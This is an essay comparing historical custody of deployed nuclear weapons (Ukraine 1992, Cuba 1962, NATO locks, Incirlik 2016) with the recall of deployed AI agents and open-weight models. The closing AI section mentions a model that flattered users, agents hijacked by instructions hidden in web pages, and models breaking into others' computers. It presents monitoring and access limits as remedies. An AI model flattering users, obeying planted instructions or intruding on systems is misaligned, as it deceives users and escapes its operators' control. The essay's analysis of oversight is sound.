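Later on 6 May, Zelentsov and his superior, General Yevgeny Maslin, announced that Ukraine had no tactical nuclear weapons left. Kravchuk, who had flown to Washington the previous morning, told reporters there that the weapons would be gone by 1 July, as planned. His defence minister, Kostyantyn Morozov, told the BBC not to take the words of "Moscow's representatives" too literally. But that evening, Morozov's ministry confirmed on Kyiv radio that the last weapons had left, and Kravchuk confirmed it the next day.

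Each side blamed the other. Shaposhnikov thought Kravchuk's aides had failed to inform their president. A spokesman for the Ukrainian embassy in Moscow said the Commonwealth command should have told Ukraine's leaders before it told the press. Zelentsov answered that Ukrainian officers had monitored the operation and that their ministry knew the last train had gone.

The officers who supervised the loading must have known that no tactical weapons were left to load. Kravchuk and Morozov either did not hear from them in time or did not want to confirm a Russian announcement before checking it. The first explanation is more likely for Kravchuk, who was travelling and had no obvious reason to deny good news at the White House.

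### Who held the warheads

In the spring of 1992, the Commonwealth command held the warheads and decided who could move or use them. In practice it acted through the 12th Main Directorate, which had passed from the Soviet defence ministry to the joint armed forces but kept its headquarters in Moscow. "We are responsible for control over them and we know where they are," Zelentsov said of the weapons.

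The evidence about the guards is less direct. In August 1991 Ukraine's parliament claimed authority over all military units on its territory, but nuclear units remained under the Commonwealth. Budjeryn found that by mid-1993 the guards at Ukraine's four central warhead depots had sworn loyalty to Ukraine. That was a year after the tactical weapons left, so in early 1992 many guards probably still answered to Moscow alone. Other depots belonged to the army, navy and air force, and their guards' loyalties may have varied.

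General Oleksandr Skipalskiy, who headed Ukrainian military intelligence in the 1990s, told RFE/RL some thirty years later that some chains of command had still led to Moscow, and that officers obeyed when a superior said Kyiv had agreed to a shipment. This is one man's recollection, but it fits the confusion of that spring, when even Kravchuk's press office did not know what he had signed.

Kravchuk could still refuse permission for the shipments, and the Commonwealth command respected his refusal for nearly eight weeks. But to keep the weapons, Ukraine would have had to use an army only months old to take depots from troops who might resist. It had been unable to stop six bombers from leaving one of its own bases. Local authorities and political movements picketed the trains, particularly in the west, but the trains still left. Skipalskiy remembered officials near a large depot in the Ivano-Frankivsk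 region calling the removal a mistake.

### Whose custody was in danger

Washington and Moscow feared that the weapons would create new nuclear states or fall into the hands of terrorists. This fear had some basis, as a member of Ukraine's parliament reported in April 1992 that looters had stolen anti-aircraft missiles from a base. But Budjeryn mentions the incident among reports of thefts from bases under Commonwealth command, so it also gave reason to doubt the organisation that was supposed to keep the warheads safe.

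The Russian journalist Pavel Felgengauer argued that tactical weapons posed a greater proliferation danger than strategic ones. An intercontinental missile with a range of more than 10,000 km is useless against a neighbour, and its warhead is too heavy for most other delivery systems. Once the tactical weapons were gone, he wrote, Ukraine would almost have to start from scratch to become a nuclear power. For the same reasons, the tactical weapons would have been the most useful ones to Ukraine if it had wanted to deter Russia.

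Skipalskiy says that Moscow wanted to deprive Ukraine of its simplest nuclear weapons and used talk of terrorism to get Washington to "twist Ukraine's arm". By his account, he ordered a review that recommended cancelling the transfer, and he saw the head of the security service put the report in a folder to take to Kravchuk. The shipments then paused for two weeks and resumed without explanation.

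His testimony is useful evidence that officials in Kyiv objected at the time, but it has weaknesses. He remembers the suspension as much shorter than it was. He admits that he does not know who advised Kravchuk or why the shipments resumed, and he is only inferring Moscow's motives. The Soviet army had begun clearing depots in the Caucasus by 1990 at the latest, so Moscow's fear of losing the weapons was older than its dispute with Ukraine. A former Soviet missile commander cited by Budjeryn dates the start of the withdrawals to the late 1980s. Moscow may have both feared losing the weapons and welcomed a reason to disarm a neighbour.

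US officials were also divided. In an interview cited by Budjeryn, Scowcroft recalled that he and Cheney had initially welcomed nuclear weapons outside Russia, thinking this would break up the old Soviet strategic complex and strengthen the new states against Moscow. The State Department put non-proliferation first, and its view prevailed.

Ukraine's leaders also worried about custody, but they thought the danger was in Russia. De Andreis and Calogero give some support for this view. In 1994 Russia still had nuclear weapons at more than 100 sites, and when war broke out in Chechnya that December, the army ran its operations from Mozdok, a town with a base for nuclear bombers. Moving Ukraine's warheads to Russia put them under a single government, but that government later had to fight separatists of its own.

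Kyiv also complained that it could not check what happened to the warheads. In May 1992 Zelentsov promised that representatives of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan would monitor the destruction, but he refused to say where Russia was storing the weapons, to keep them from terrorists. Skipalskiy says that the Russians showed Ukrainian observers a building but let nobody inside, so no one saw a warhead destroyed. No independent record confirms or refutes his account. Even if Zelentsov meant what he said, the secrecy made proper checking difficult, because observers who do not know where the warheads are cannot tell how many remain.

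### The inheritance claim

Some Ukrainian politicians thought the weapons belonged to Ukraine no matter who guarded them. In September 1991 Vyacheslav Chornovil, a leader of the independence movement, called Ukraine "the rightful heir" to Soviet resources on its territory, including weapons. Parliament claimed all Soviet property in Ukraine the same month. Russia insisted that it was the Soviet Union's only nuclear successor.

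The foreign ministry set out the claim more fully in a memorandum of December 1992. The ministry argued that all four republics with nuclear weapons had gained an equal right to become nuclear states, and that Ukraine had chosen not to use that right. Ukraine had therefore not tried to gain control of the warheads, the ministry said, but it owned the materials in them, including those in the tactical warheads that had already left the country.

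Budjeryn interprets this as a demand for equal standing with Russia and for payment, since the warheads contained valuable uranium. She finds few Ukrainian politicians who wanted a lasting nuclear deterrent. But the claim did not fit the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides states into those with nuclear weapons and those without, and has no category for a state that owns warheads but does not control them. To Western governments, the claim looked like a first step towards keeping the weapons. Ukraine also worked out most of its case late, in 1992 and 1993, when it had no tactical weapons left to withhold.

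### Why the strategic weapons took four more years

| | Tactical weapons | Strategic weapons |
|---|---|---|
| In Ukraine in 1991 | about 2,600 to 4,200 warheads | 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, and 44 bombers with about 600 cruise missiles |
| Main agreements | Alma-Ata, December 1991; accord with Yeltsin, April 1992 | Lisbon Protocol, May 1992; Trilateral Statement, January 1994 |
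| What Ukraine obtained before the last ones left | a role in monitoring their destruction | reactor fuel, aid and security assurances |
| Last ones left | 6 May 1992 | 1 June 1996 |

Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan became parties to START at Lisbon and promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ukraine's parliament ratified START in November 1993 but attached thirteen conditions and proposed to eliminate only 36% of the launchers and 42% of the warheads. Under the Trilateral Statement, Ukraine agreed to send every warhead to Russia, and Russia agreed to supply reactor fuel in return for the uranium. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the day the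 memorandum was signed.

The tactical weapons were easier to move than the strategic ones because their warheads were stored separately from the guns and aircraft meant to deliver them, so Ukraine could give up the warheads and keep the guns. Removing the strategic force also meant emptying silos and dismantling missiles, some of which were full of toxic fuel. In April 1992, Ukrainian experts told Kravchuk that they could not do this safely by the end of 1994, the date he had agreed to.

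But ease of transport cannot be the whole explanation. Belarus's strategic missiles were on mobile launchers that could be driven out, and Belarus had asked for nothing in return when it agreed to give them up. Yet the last missiles left only in November 1996, because President Lukashenko had suspended their withdrawal in 1995.

The legal form of the agreements probably mattered more. Presidents could agree between themselves on what to do with the tactical weapons, and Kravchuk resumed the shipments despite parliament's resolution. But the parliaments of all the countries involved had to ratify START, which gave members of Ukraine's parliament a chance to set conditions. Timing also mattered, since Kravchuk made his promise when Ukraine was seeking recognition, and half the tactical weapons had left Ukraine before he objected.

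### Who gained and who paid

Ukraine was eventually compensated for its tactical warheads. Yeltsin had refused in April 1993 to discuss paying for them, but Budjeryn reports that a secret annex to the Trilateral Statement included them in the compensation. De Andreis and Calogero instead describe a reported cancellation of some of Ukraine's energy debt. Either way, Russia agreed to pay almost two years after the warheads had left, while Ukraine still had strategic warheads to bargain with. Belarus gave up its tactical weapons without bargaining and got no benefits from Russia.

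Russia gained the most from the transfer. It got all the warheads and no longer had to fear a neighbour with short-range nuclear weapons. The United States could deal with one government instead of several. Ukraine also benefited, because it no longer had tactical nuclear depots under Moscow's command on its territory. On the day the last train crossed the border, Kravchuk was at the White House, where he obtained a trade agreement and $110 million in agricultural credits. But he had given up a means of pressing Russia before Russia had kept its promise to destroy the warheads.

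Skipalskiy saw the loss of a deterrent as more serious. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, despite the promises it had made in Budapest. It is very uncertain whether tactical weapons would have prevented this. Ukraine would have had to seize the depots, get past any locks and learn to do the regular maintenance the warheads needed. Its foreign ministry warned in 1993 that keeping nuclear weapons would have overwhelmingly negative consequences abroad. The tactical weapons' value in bargaining is clearer, because Ukraine later received fuel and aid for giving up its strategic weapons.

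Moving the warheads to Russia left fewer governments that could lose one, which benefited other countries too. The burden fell mainly on Ukraine, which had to trust Russia to destroy the warheads Ukraine had given up and not to threaten it with the ones Russia kept.

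## Cuba in 1962, NATO's use locks and Incirlik in 2016

In 1991 and 1992, governments had good reasons to withdraw warheads besides the fear of losing them, such as the end of the Warsaw Pact and the age of the weapons. They have had the same fear when those other reasons were weaker. In November 1962 the Soviet Union took its tactical warheads home from Cuba, partly because it no longer trusted its ally. The United States was also worried about its allies that year, but it decided to fit locks to its weapons in Europe and kept sending more. After the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, many people urged Washington to remove its bombs from the air base at Incirlik, but it has never announced their removal.

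### The warheads Kennedy did not know about

The public part of the Cuban missile crisis ended on 28 October 1962, when Nikita Khrushchev promised to withdraw the weapons that the Americans called offensive. John F. Kennedy took this to mean the medium-range missiles, and soon insisted on the Il-28 bombers as well. He did not know that the Soviet force also had 98 tactical nuclear warheads. The National Security Archive (2013), drawing on Soviet military documents, counts 80 for short-range cruise missiles, 12 for Luna battlefield rockets and 6 bombs for the Il-28s. American analysts had seen a Luna launcher in photographs but doubted that nuclear warheads had come with it, and they mistook the cruise missiles for conventional coastal defences. Former American officials learned about the tactical warheads only in 1992.

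The warheads were there to stop an American landing, and Soviet troops could have used them without help from Moscow. Kramer (1995) found in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* that the warheads had no technical safeguards to block their use. The Soviet commander, General Issa Pliyev, would still have needed the cooperation of troops all along the chain of command to use them.

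Historians disagree about whether Pliyev ever had permission to use the weapons. In September 1962 the defence ministry drafted an order letting him fire them at an invading force if he lost contact with Moscow, but the minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. Kramer concludes that Pliyev had no such authority. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the operation, said in 1992 that commanders had received this authority orally before they left for Cuba. The Archive's editors think Soviet troops would almost certainly have fired tactical weapons at an American landing, even without a signed order.

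On 26 October Pliyev told Moscow that he had decided to move warheads closer to their missiles, and asked for authority to prepare them for launch. Moscow refused both. The next day Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, prohibited any use of nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. PAVLOV was Pliyev's code name. So at the height of the crisis, Soviet leaders were already worried that their own commander might use the weapons without authorisation. They responded with an order and left the warheads where they were. On the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October, Soviet troops were still unloading tactical warheads from a ship. In a telegram of about 5 November, Malinovsky told Pliyev that nobody had discussed withdrawing them and that they should stay in Cuba under his command.

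### Mikoyan's talks with Castro

Khrushchev had made his bargain with Kennedy without consulting Fidel Castro, who was furious. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy prime minister, flew to Havana in early November to save the alliance. He told the Cubans that they would keep every weapon except those Khrushchev had promised to remove. On 8 November he proposed that Soviet specialists train the Cubans and gradually hand over all the remaining weapons. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko approved the proposal the next day.

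The National Security Archive (2012) probably goes too far when it describes Cuba, on the strength of this plan, as preparing to become the first nuclear power in Latin America. The historian James Hershberg's similar remark to the Miami Herald probably does too. Khrushchev (1962) wrote to Mikoyan on 11 November that it would later make sense to transfer the remaining weapons, but his examples were tanks and armoured personnel carriers. In the telegram that does deal with the warheads, Malinovsky kept them under Soviet command. But Mikoyan did encourage Castro to think that the warheads were part of the plan. On 13 November he promised Castro the force's most advanced weapons "over the course of time" and added that even inspectors on the ground could hardly find the warheads.

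Relations were already deteriorating by then. Khrushchev had decided to give up the Il-28s as well, days after Mikoyan promised the Cubans that there would be no more concessions. Castro complained to Mikoyan that the removals undermined Cuba's "sovereign right" to choose its own weapons, according to a record published by the University of Maryland Digital Archive. He also ordered Cuban gunners to shoot at low-flying American aircraft. On 16 November someone at a meeting of the Presidium, the Soviet Communist Party's top decision-making body, called Castro's position "unreasonable and screechy", according to notes in the same archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962).

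On 20 November Castro instructed Carlos Lechuga, Cuba's representative at the United Nations, to use the tactical weapons as leverage in negotiations, writing that Cuba possessed them and should keep them. Around midnight on 21 November, Mikoyan cabled Moscow to recommend withdrawing all of them. He suggested telling Castro that an unpublished Soviet law prohibited the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries, a law Mikoyan had almost certainly made up. The Presidium agreed the next morning.

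Mikoyan met Castro for four hours that evening. The Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of A I Mikoyan’s Conversation with Comrades F Castro O Dorticós* (1962), shows that Castro first asked whether the tactical weapons were still in Cuba, since Kennedy had just said that all nuclear weapons were gone. Mikoyan said they were, and that the Americans did not know. When he brought up the law, Castro asked whether the weapons could stay in Soviet hands instead. Mikoyan said no, because without a Soviet base the remaining officers would only be advisers to the Cuban army. Castro asked when the Soviet Union would repeal the law.

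Soviet troops began moving the warheads to the port of Mariel on 25 November. The freighter *Arkhangelsk* left with them on 1 December, 59 days after the first warheads had arrived. The Luna rockets and cruise missiles stayed in Cuba with conventional warheads, so Cuba kept the means of delivering nuclear weapons after the weapons themselves were gone, as Ukraine did thirty years later.

### How much distrust of Castro explains

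The United States had not asked the Soviet Union to remove the tactical warheads, so American pressure cannot directly explain their withdrawal. The warheads were not obsolete either, which makes Cuba a better test than 1991. In early November the Soviet leaders meant to leave the warheads in Cuba, but they removed them after two weeks of quarrels with Castro. This sequence suggests that his behaviour changed their minds.

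The dates are less certain than this sequence suggests. An order from Malinovsky to Pliyev to ship the warheads home is dated 20 November, the day of Castro's message to Lechuga and before Mikoyan's recommendation. If the date is right, the defence ministry was already preparing to withdraw them, and the message to Lechuga can hardly have been the reason, though the earlier quarrels could have been. The Archive's editors think the date may be a mistake, or that the ministry was anticipating a political decision. The order also names a different ship from the one that sailed, so it may have been a draft.

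On 3 December the Presidium heard Mikoyan's report. The meeting notes, also in the University of Maryland Digital Archive, record the remark that the Cubans "are unreliable allies". The remark appears after the names of Malinovsky and Alexei Kosygin, but the website's introduction attributes it to Khrushchev. The warheads had left two days earlier, so the speaker may have been justifying a decision already made.

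Moscow also had reason to worry that the Americans might find out about the warheads. Kennedy had just told the public that the nuclear weapons were gone, and a discovery would have restarted the crisis. Castro's message to Lechuga increased this danger because it proposed revealing the warheads. Mikoyan's answer about leaving them in Soviet hands also suggests that he was concerned about more than Cubans firing one. Soviet custody would have dealt with that risk, at least while Soviet troops stayed, but it would not have stopped Castro from talking about the warheads or bargaining with them.

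No one has shown that the Cubans tried to seize a warhead. Moscow's fear of losing control was broader than a fear of theft. It worried about what Cuba might do because the weapons were there, and this worry was probably the main reason for the withdrawal.

The Soviet Union still stationed nuclear weapons abroad after the Cuban crisis. Kramer found that Moscow signed agreements to store warheads in Czechoslovakia and Hungary in 1965 and in Poland in early 1967, and that it eventually kept thousands of tactical weapons in Eastern Europe. Soviet troops had sole custody of all of them. A senior East European officer later said that nobody from his side could enter the storage sites. Kramer thinks that Moscow already favoured exclusive control and that Cuba greatly strengthened this preference, but he calls his conclusions tentative because he could not see the most important documents, which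 are in Moscow. If he is right, the Cuban experience led the Soviet Union to control its deployed weapons more strictly rather than deploy fewer of them.

### What Congress found at the NATO bases

In Western Europe the Americans had been much less strict. The Atomic Energy Act required the United States to keep custody of its nuclear weapons unless war broke out. When Congress amended the act in 1958 to allow more nuclear cooperation with allies, officials gave the impression that Americans would keep the warheads under separate lock and key. Within months, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for both houses of Congress, discovered that the Pentagon had mounted warheads on some allied weapons. *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, a 1965 newspaper report in Papers Past, traces the later controls to this discovery.

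Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, travelled as an adviser with a subcommittee that inspected NATO bases in November and December 1960. He later recalled seeing fighter-bombers with German markings at the end of a runway, loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single young American soldier with a rifle. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if a pilot tried to take off, and found that nobody had given him instructions for that.

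Representative Chet Holifield, who chaired the committee, later said at a hearing that the United States had "technical custody" at these bases, according to a transcript released by the National Security Archive. But a government memorandum on the committee's study, also published by the Archive, records its view that this custody was "fictional" and that the weapons were really in the joint possession of the United States and its allies. An armed sentry might have been enough to meet the legal requirement for custody, but he could have done little to stop a determined pilot.

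The Pentagon had told the State Department little about any of this. When the department tried to send people to look at typical sites, General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, objected to a purely American inspection of NATO bases. One official got as far as Paris, according to another memorandum from the National Security Archive. Norstad was responsible for keeping the weapons ready to fire, and he could also limit who learned how well they were guarded.

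Norstad had a real military problem, however. The committee acknowledged in its own study that troops who had to wait for his permission to use tactical nuclear weapons could be overrun at the border before they received it. Pulling the weapons back would have lengthened the delay.

### Kennedy's order and how a lock works

Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to allied forces until plans for locks were under way, according to a National Security Archive briefing. A text reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence* reports that a task force under General Earle Partridge had meanwhile recommended steps to prevent anyone from seizing weapons assigned to allied units. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the task force had not focused on weapon security and that the Pentagon should look into it further.

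The subcommittee had recommended electronic devices to improve both custody and command. According to a hearing transcript from the National Security Archive, the committee had been interested in such a device since 1960, when it asked Agnew and John Foster, another weapons scientist, to study it. Officials called it a "permissive link", and later a "permissive action link".

The Americans guarding a weapon would not know the combination to its lock. Their superiors would send it only when they authorised the weapon's use, according to a contemporary summary published by the National Security Archive. An allied pilot could still take off with a locked bomb and drop it, but he could not cause a nuclear explosion. American officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged person might try to fire one. The lock dealt with both dangers because neither would have the combination.

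On 1 May 1962 Bundy and other officials told Holifield and senior members of his committee that the president had recently decided to resume sending weapons to allied forces. The National Security Archive's *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) is the official note of that meeting. Kennedy did not formally commit himself to the locks until five weeks later, on 6 June. His order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), covered all nuclear weapons already with NATO commands or on their way to them, whether for American or allied forces.

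So Kennedy resumed the shipments because locks had been promised, before he had formally committed the government to buying any. The committee was pleased with his decision but worried about fitting the devices to every weapon before anyone had experience of using them. The government asked Congress for another $23.3 million. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) shows that the programme received top priority for national resources in March 1963, so it was apparently still unfinished. The allies therefore probably had weapons without locks for some time.

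A lock does not stop anyone from taking the weapon, and a thief who cannot set it off still has its nuclear material, which could go into a new weapon. It also does not protect against a person who has the code, including a leader who orders an attack by mistake. The task force whose views appear in the 1962 summary also worried that an enemy could destroy weapons in Europe before anyone could authorise their use.

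The locks also did not settle whether joint possession was legal. Nor did they give the Italian government the say it wanted in the use of any nuclear weapon on its soil, since only Americans held the codes. But they solved the problem that bothered Kennedy most without requiring him to take weapons away from allies who wanted them.

The fear restrained deployment for a while, because Kennedy had stopped the shipments, but the lock ended that restraint. The American stock in Europe continued to grow until 1971, when it reached about 7,300 weapons, according to Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, who estimates nuclear stocks from public evidence. The locks made it easier for a worried president to agree to more weapons, but saying they caused the growth would go too far. NATO wanted the weapons anyway to make up for what it saw as Soviet superiority in conventional forces,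 and might have accepted them with only extra guards to protect them.

### The coup attempt at Incirlik

By 2016 only a small part of that stock was left. Kristensen estimated that about 50 of the roughly 180 American bombs in Europe were at Incirlik, a Turkish air base about 110 km from the Syrian border. They were in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters, inside an area the Americans had recently surrounded with a double fence. The United States does not officially confirm where it keeps such weapons.

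On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik refuelled fighters flown by the plotters. The government closed the airspace around the base and cut off its outside electricity, so the Americans there relied on generators for about a week. Turkish police arrested the base commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, on suspicion of taking part in the coup. He had reportedly asked the Americans for asylum, and they had refused.

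American troops guarded the bombs, which Van did not control, and there is no public evidence that anyone tried to reach the vaults. But Van was responsible for the surrounding base and had apparently joined a rebellion, and the government fighting that rebellion had shown that it could cut the base off. In August the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, said that no one could know whether the United States could have kept control of the bombs in a long civil conflict.

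Steven Andreasen, who had worked on arms control in the Clinton White House, argued that month for removing the bombs. The military case for keeping them was weak because the United States had no nuclear-capable fighters permanently based at Incirlik and, in a war, would have had to fly some in to collect the bombs. It was also doubtful whether Turkish pilots still trained to deliver them. The Pentagon had sent its personnel's families home from the base that spring because of the danger of terrorism.

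Kori Schake, a former official in George W. Bush's administration, replied that nobody could set off the bombs without the codes, even if Turkey became hostile. The bombs' locks are far better than those of 1962, and modern versions disable the weapon after a limited number of wrong attempts. Schake's argument is strong if the threat is a gang or a mutinous battalion, but weaker if it is a government that surrounds the base and can wait. Such a government might not want to use a bomb, since it could gain a good deal by refusing to let the Americans take them home.

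Other objections to removal were political. Many Turks believed that Washington had supported the coup, and removing the bombs that summer would have looked like a judgement on Turkey's reliability. NATO members closer to Russia, which had annexed Crimea two years earlier, might have seen it as a retreat. Some analysts also feared that Turkey would want its own nuclear weapons if the American ones left. Their fear gained some support in September 2019, when Erdoğan complained that other countries had nuclear missiles but told Turkey it could not have them. By most accounts the bombs were still at Incirlik then, so keeping them there had not stopped him from wanting the option.

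Removing the bombs would also have been awkward. In principle, an American president could order it without Turkey's consent, since the weapons are American. But transport aircraft would have had to land at a Turkish base and leave through Turkish airspace, which Turkey had just closed. The best time to remove them would have been before the coup attempt, when there was much less pressure to do so.

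The question came up again in October 2019, when Turkey invaded north-eastern Syria despite American objections. The New York Times reported that American officials were reviewing plans to evacuate about 50 bombs, and quoted one as saying the bombs had become Erdoğan's hostages. No one has confirmed that an evacuation followed. By 2023 Kristensen and his colleagues had lowered their estimate for Incirlik to 20 to 30 bombs, and in 2025 they still listed the base among the American nuclear sites in Europe.

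If the lower number is right, the United States may have removed some bombs after the coup attempt. We can't tell from the estimate when or why it did so, and the lower number may partly reflect better information about how many bombs had been there all along. A secret withdrawal is possible, since the Soviet one from Cuba stayed secret for thirty years. But based on the public evidence, most experts believe some bombs remained long after the scare.

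### When the fear leads to withdrawal

| | Cuba, 1962 | NATO, 1960 to 1963 | Incirlik, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of the weapons | lower after Kennedy's conditional promise not to invade | high, since NATO planned to use them early | low, with no American nuclear fighters based there |
| Cost of removal to the alliance | high | high | high |
| Technical fix | no locks on the warheads | locks, within a year or two | locks and vaults already in place |
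| Who could order removal | Soviet leaders, with Soviet troops and ships | the American president | the American president, with Turkish airspace in the way |
| Result | all warheads removed | locks fitted, more weapons sent | no announced removal |

Low military value was not enough to bring about a withdrawal. The bombs at Incirlik were probably the least useful of all these weapons, and some of them apparently stayed. The damage that withdrawal would do to the alliance cannot explain the different results either, because it was serious in all three cases. Castro was at least as angry as the Turks or West Germans would have been, and Moscow removed the warheads anyway.

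The availability of a technical fix explains more. Kennedy could have use locks fitted to NATO's weapons and did so, and by 2016 later versions of those locks gave the Americans an argument for leaving the bombs at Incirlik. Moscow had nothing similar in Cuba. But even if Soviet engineers had been able to fit locks in November 1962, they would not have solved Moscow's problem, because Castro could have told the world about a locked warhead as easily as an unlocked one. At Incirlik, a lock could keep Turkey from using a bomb but not from holding it. A technical fix seems to prevent withdrawal when leaders fear unauthorised use, and to help much less when they fear how a host government might exploit the weapon's presence.

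Secrecy also made withdrawal easier for Moscow. Neither the Americans nor the Cuban public knew about the warheads, so Khrushchev could remove them without appearing to make another concession. Incirlik was under public scrutiny in 2016, so removing the bombs would have publicly embarrassed Turkey. Bush avoided a similar problem in South Korea in 1991 by announcing a worldwide withdrawal, which did not single out any ally. The United States could have done the same in 2016 only by giving up its bombs in the rest of Europe as well.

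In these cases, leaders who feared losing control of the weapons usually tried first to improve their control, with an order to Pliyev, a lock or a better fence. The cases therefore do not support the general claim that this fear restrains deployment. Soviet leaders did withdraw the weapons from Cuba, where none of these measures would have controlled Castro and where Soviet troops could load the warheads onto a Soviet ship without asking anyone. Three well-known cases cannot show how often this happens, but they suggest that controls that work well enough can keep weapons in place for decades, even where a government would probably not put them if they were not already there.

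## Who can recall AI systems once they are deployed

Governments that worried about their tactical nuclear weapons always had physical objects they could collect. A freighter brought the Soviet warheads home from Cuba, and trains brought thousands out of Ukraine. Recalling a deployed AI system means withdrawing it from its users or disabling it, and who can do that depends mainly on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, so the developer can change it or switch it off. An open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, are available for download, and anyone with suitable computers can run and alter them.

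In late 2026 AI is spreading in four main ways, and control is divided differently in each.

| Form | Who can switch it off | What recall involves | What others now control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agents for consumers | the developer for everyone, each user for one account | disabling the service or replacing the model | users choose the tasks and which accounts the agent may use |
| Open-weight models | whoever runs each copy | deleting every copy | running, altering and copying the model |
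| Models under test at contractors | the developer and the tester | ending the test and cutting off access | the contractor builds the test environment and its network connections |
| Military systems | the armed forces; the developer's power is unclear | replacing the model inside a larger system | officers choose the targets, the pace and the amount of checking |

### Two ways to lose control

An operator can lose control of a system in two ways. The system can pass to other people, who then decide what it does, or it can act against the operator's intent while the operator still has it. Of the dangers Blair described in 1991, theft and seizure by a republic are examples of the first. Unauthorised use by a unit is closer to the second, but the danger came from the soldiers, since a warhead does nothing by itself. An AI agent carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction,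 so it does some of the soldiers' work as well as the weapon's.

A model can break into someone else's computers even when the company that made it has excellent custody of its weights. Better security for the weights would not prevent this, because nobody has taken them. The remedies are better training, monitoring, and limits on what the system can reach. Conversely, a company that publishes its weights deliberately gives up custody, even if the model has never misbehaved.

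Every copy of a model has had the same training, so a flaw in one is present in all of them, whereas a mutiny at one Soviet depot did not mean that the next would mutiny. The developer of a hosted model can correct the flaw everywhere at once. If the weights are public, the developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people use it.

### Hosted agents

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for consumers, on 8 September 2026, promising that it would proactively help people meet their goals (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

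Fewer people use it regularly. *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, in The Information, cites internal figures showing that more than 3 million people give Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million use it in some way. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that about 25% of the people who had set up Muse used it every day, which would be about 2.5 million people (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*). Either most weekly users come back every day, or the internal figures are from an earlier week.

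Many of these users have connected Muse to their email or calendars. It can also make purchases through Plaid, which links payment apps to bank accounts. Сизов reports that more than a quarter of active users who shopped through Muse spent over $200 per purchase on average. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that demand was so high that Zuckerberg had to get the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits.

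OpenAI's agents, called Dots, have similar powers. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts its user connects, and it can start tasks unprompted. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices a price cut on a television its user has just bought and requests a refund once the user approves. OpenAI first offered Dots in September to subscribers on its more expensive plans, and on 2 December it extended them to those paying $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots are on by default for organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise, so an employer who does not want them has to turn them off.

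OpenAI and Meta can disable these agents for everyone within hours, or switch them to a different model, whereas the Soviet General Staff had to send a convoy or an aircraft to every depot. Users can also disconnect an account from an agent, and a bank can refuse an agent's payments.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, within days because it had made the model flatter users. That August OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but soon restored it for paying customers because so many people complained. The second episode suggests that users' opposition is the main obstacle to recalling a popular hosted model. Users would probably object more strongly to losing an agent that handles their email and shopping than to losing a chatbot.

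The developer also has money at stake. Osmonbekov reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Zuckerberg expects Muse eventually to bring in more per user than the few hundred dollars a year he says Facebook and Meta's other apps bring in now. Meta is building enough computing capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years. The larger the service becomes, the more money Meta would lose by switching it off over a suspected problem.

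Meta may also find it harder to know when to switch off the service. Zuckerberg has announced a future version, the "Muse Confidential VM", that would prevent even Meta from seeing users' content. This would protect users from Meta and from anyone who broke into its systems. Meta could still switch off the service, but staff who cannot see what an agent is doing will presumably take longer to notice that it is doing something wrong.

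Shutting an agent down quickly does not undo what it has already done. An email it sent stays in the recipient's inbox, and a seller may refuse to refund a purchase it made. Outsiders can also try to steer an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or message that it reads. If this works, the developer still has the system but a stranger decides part of what it does, so the two kinds of loss overlap.

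### Open-weight models

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that it promoted as an American alternative to Chinese ones. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests. The French company Mistral had published the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

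Weights are computer files. A developer can remove them from its website, change the licence or stop issuing new versions, but none of this affects the copies on other people's computers, which run without contacting the developer. A government could order everyone to delete their copies, but it would have to find out who had them, and holders in other countries could ignore the order.

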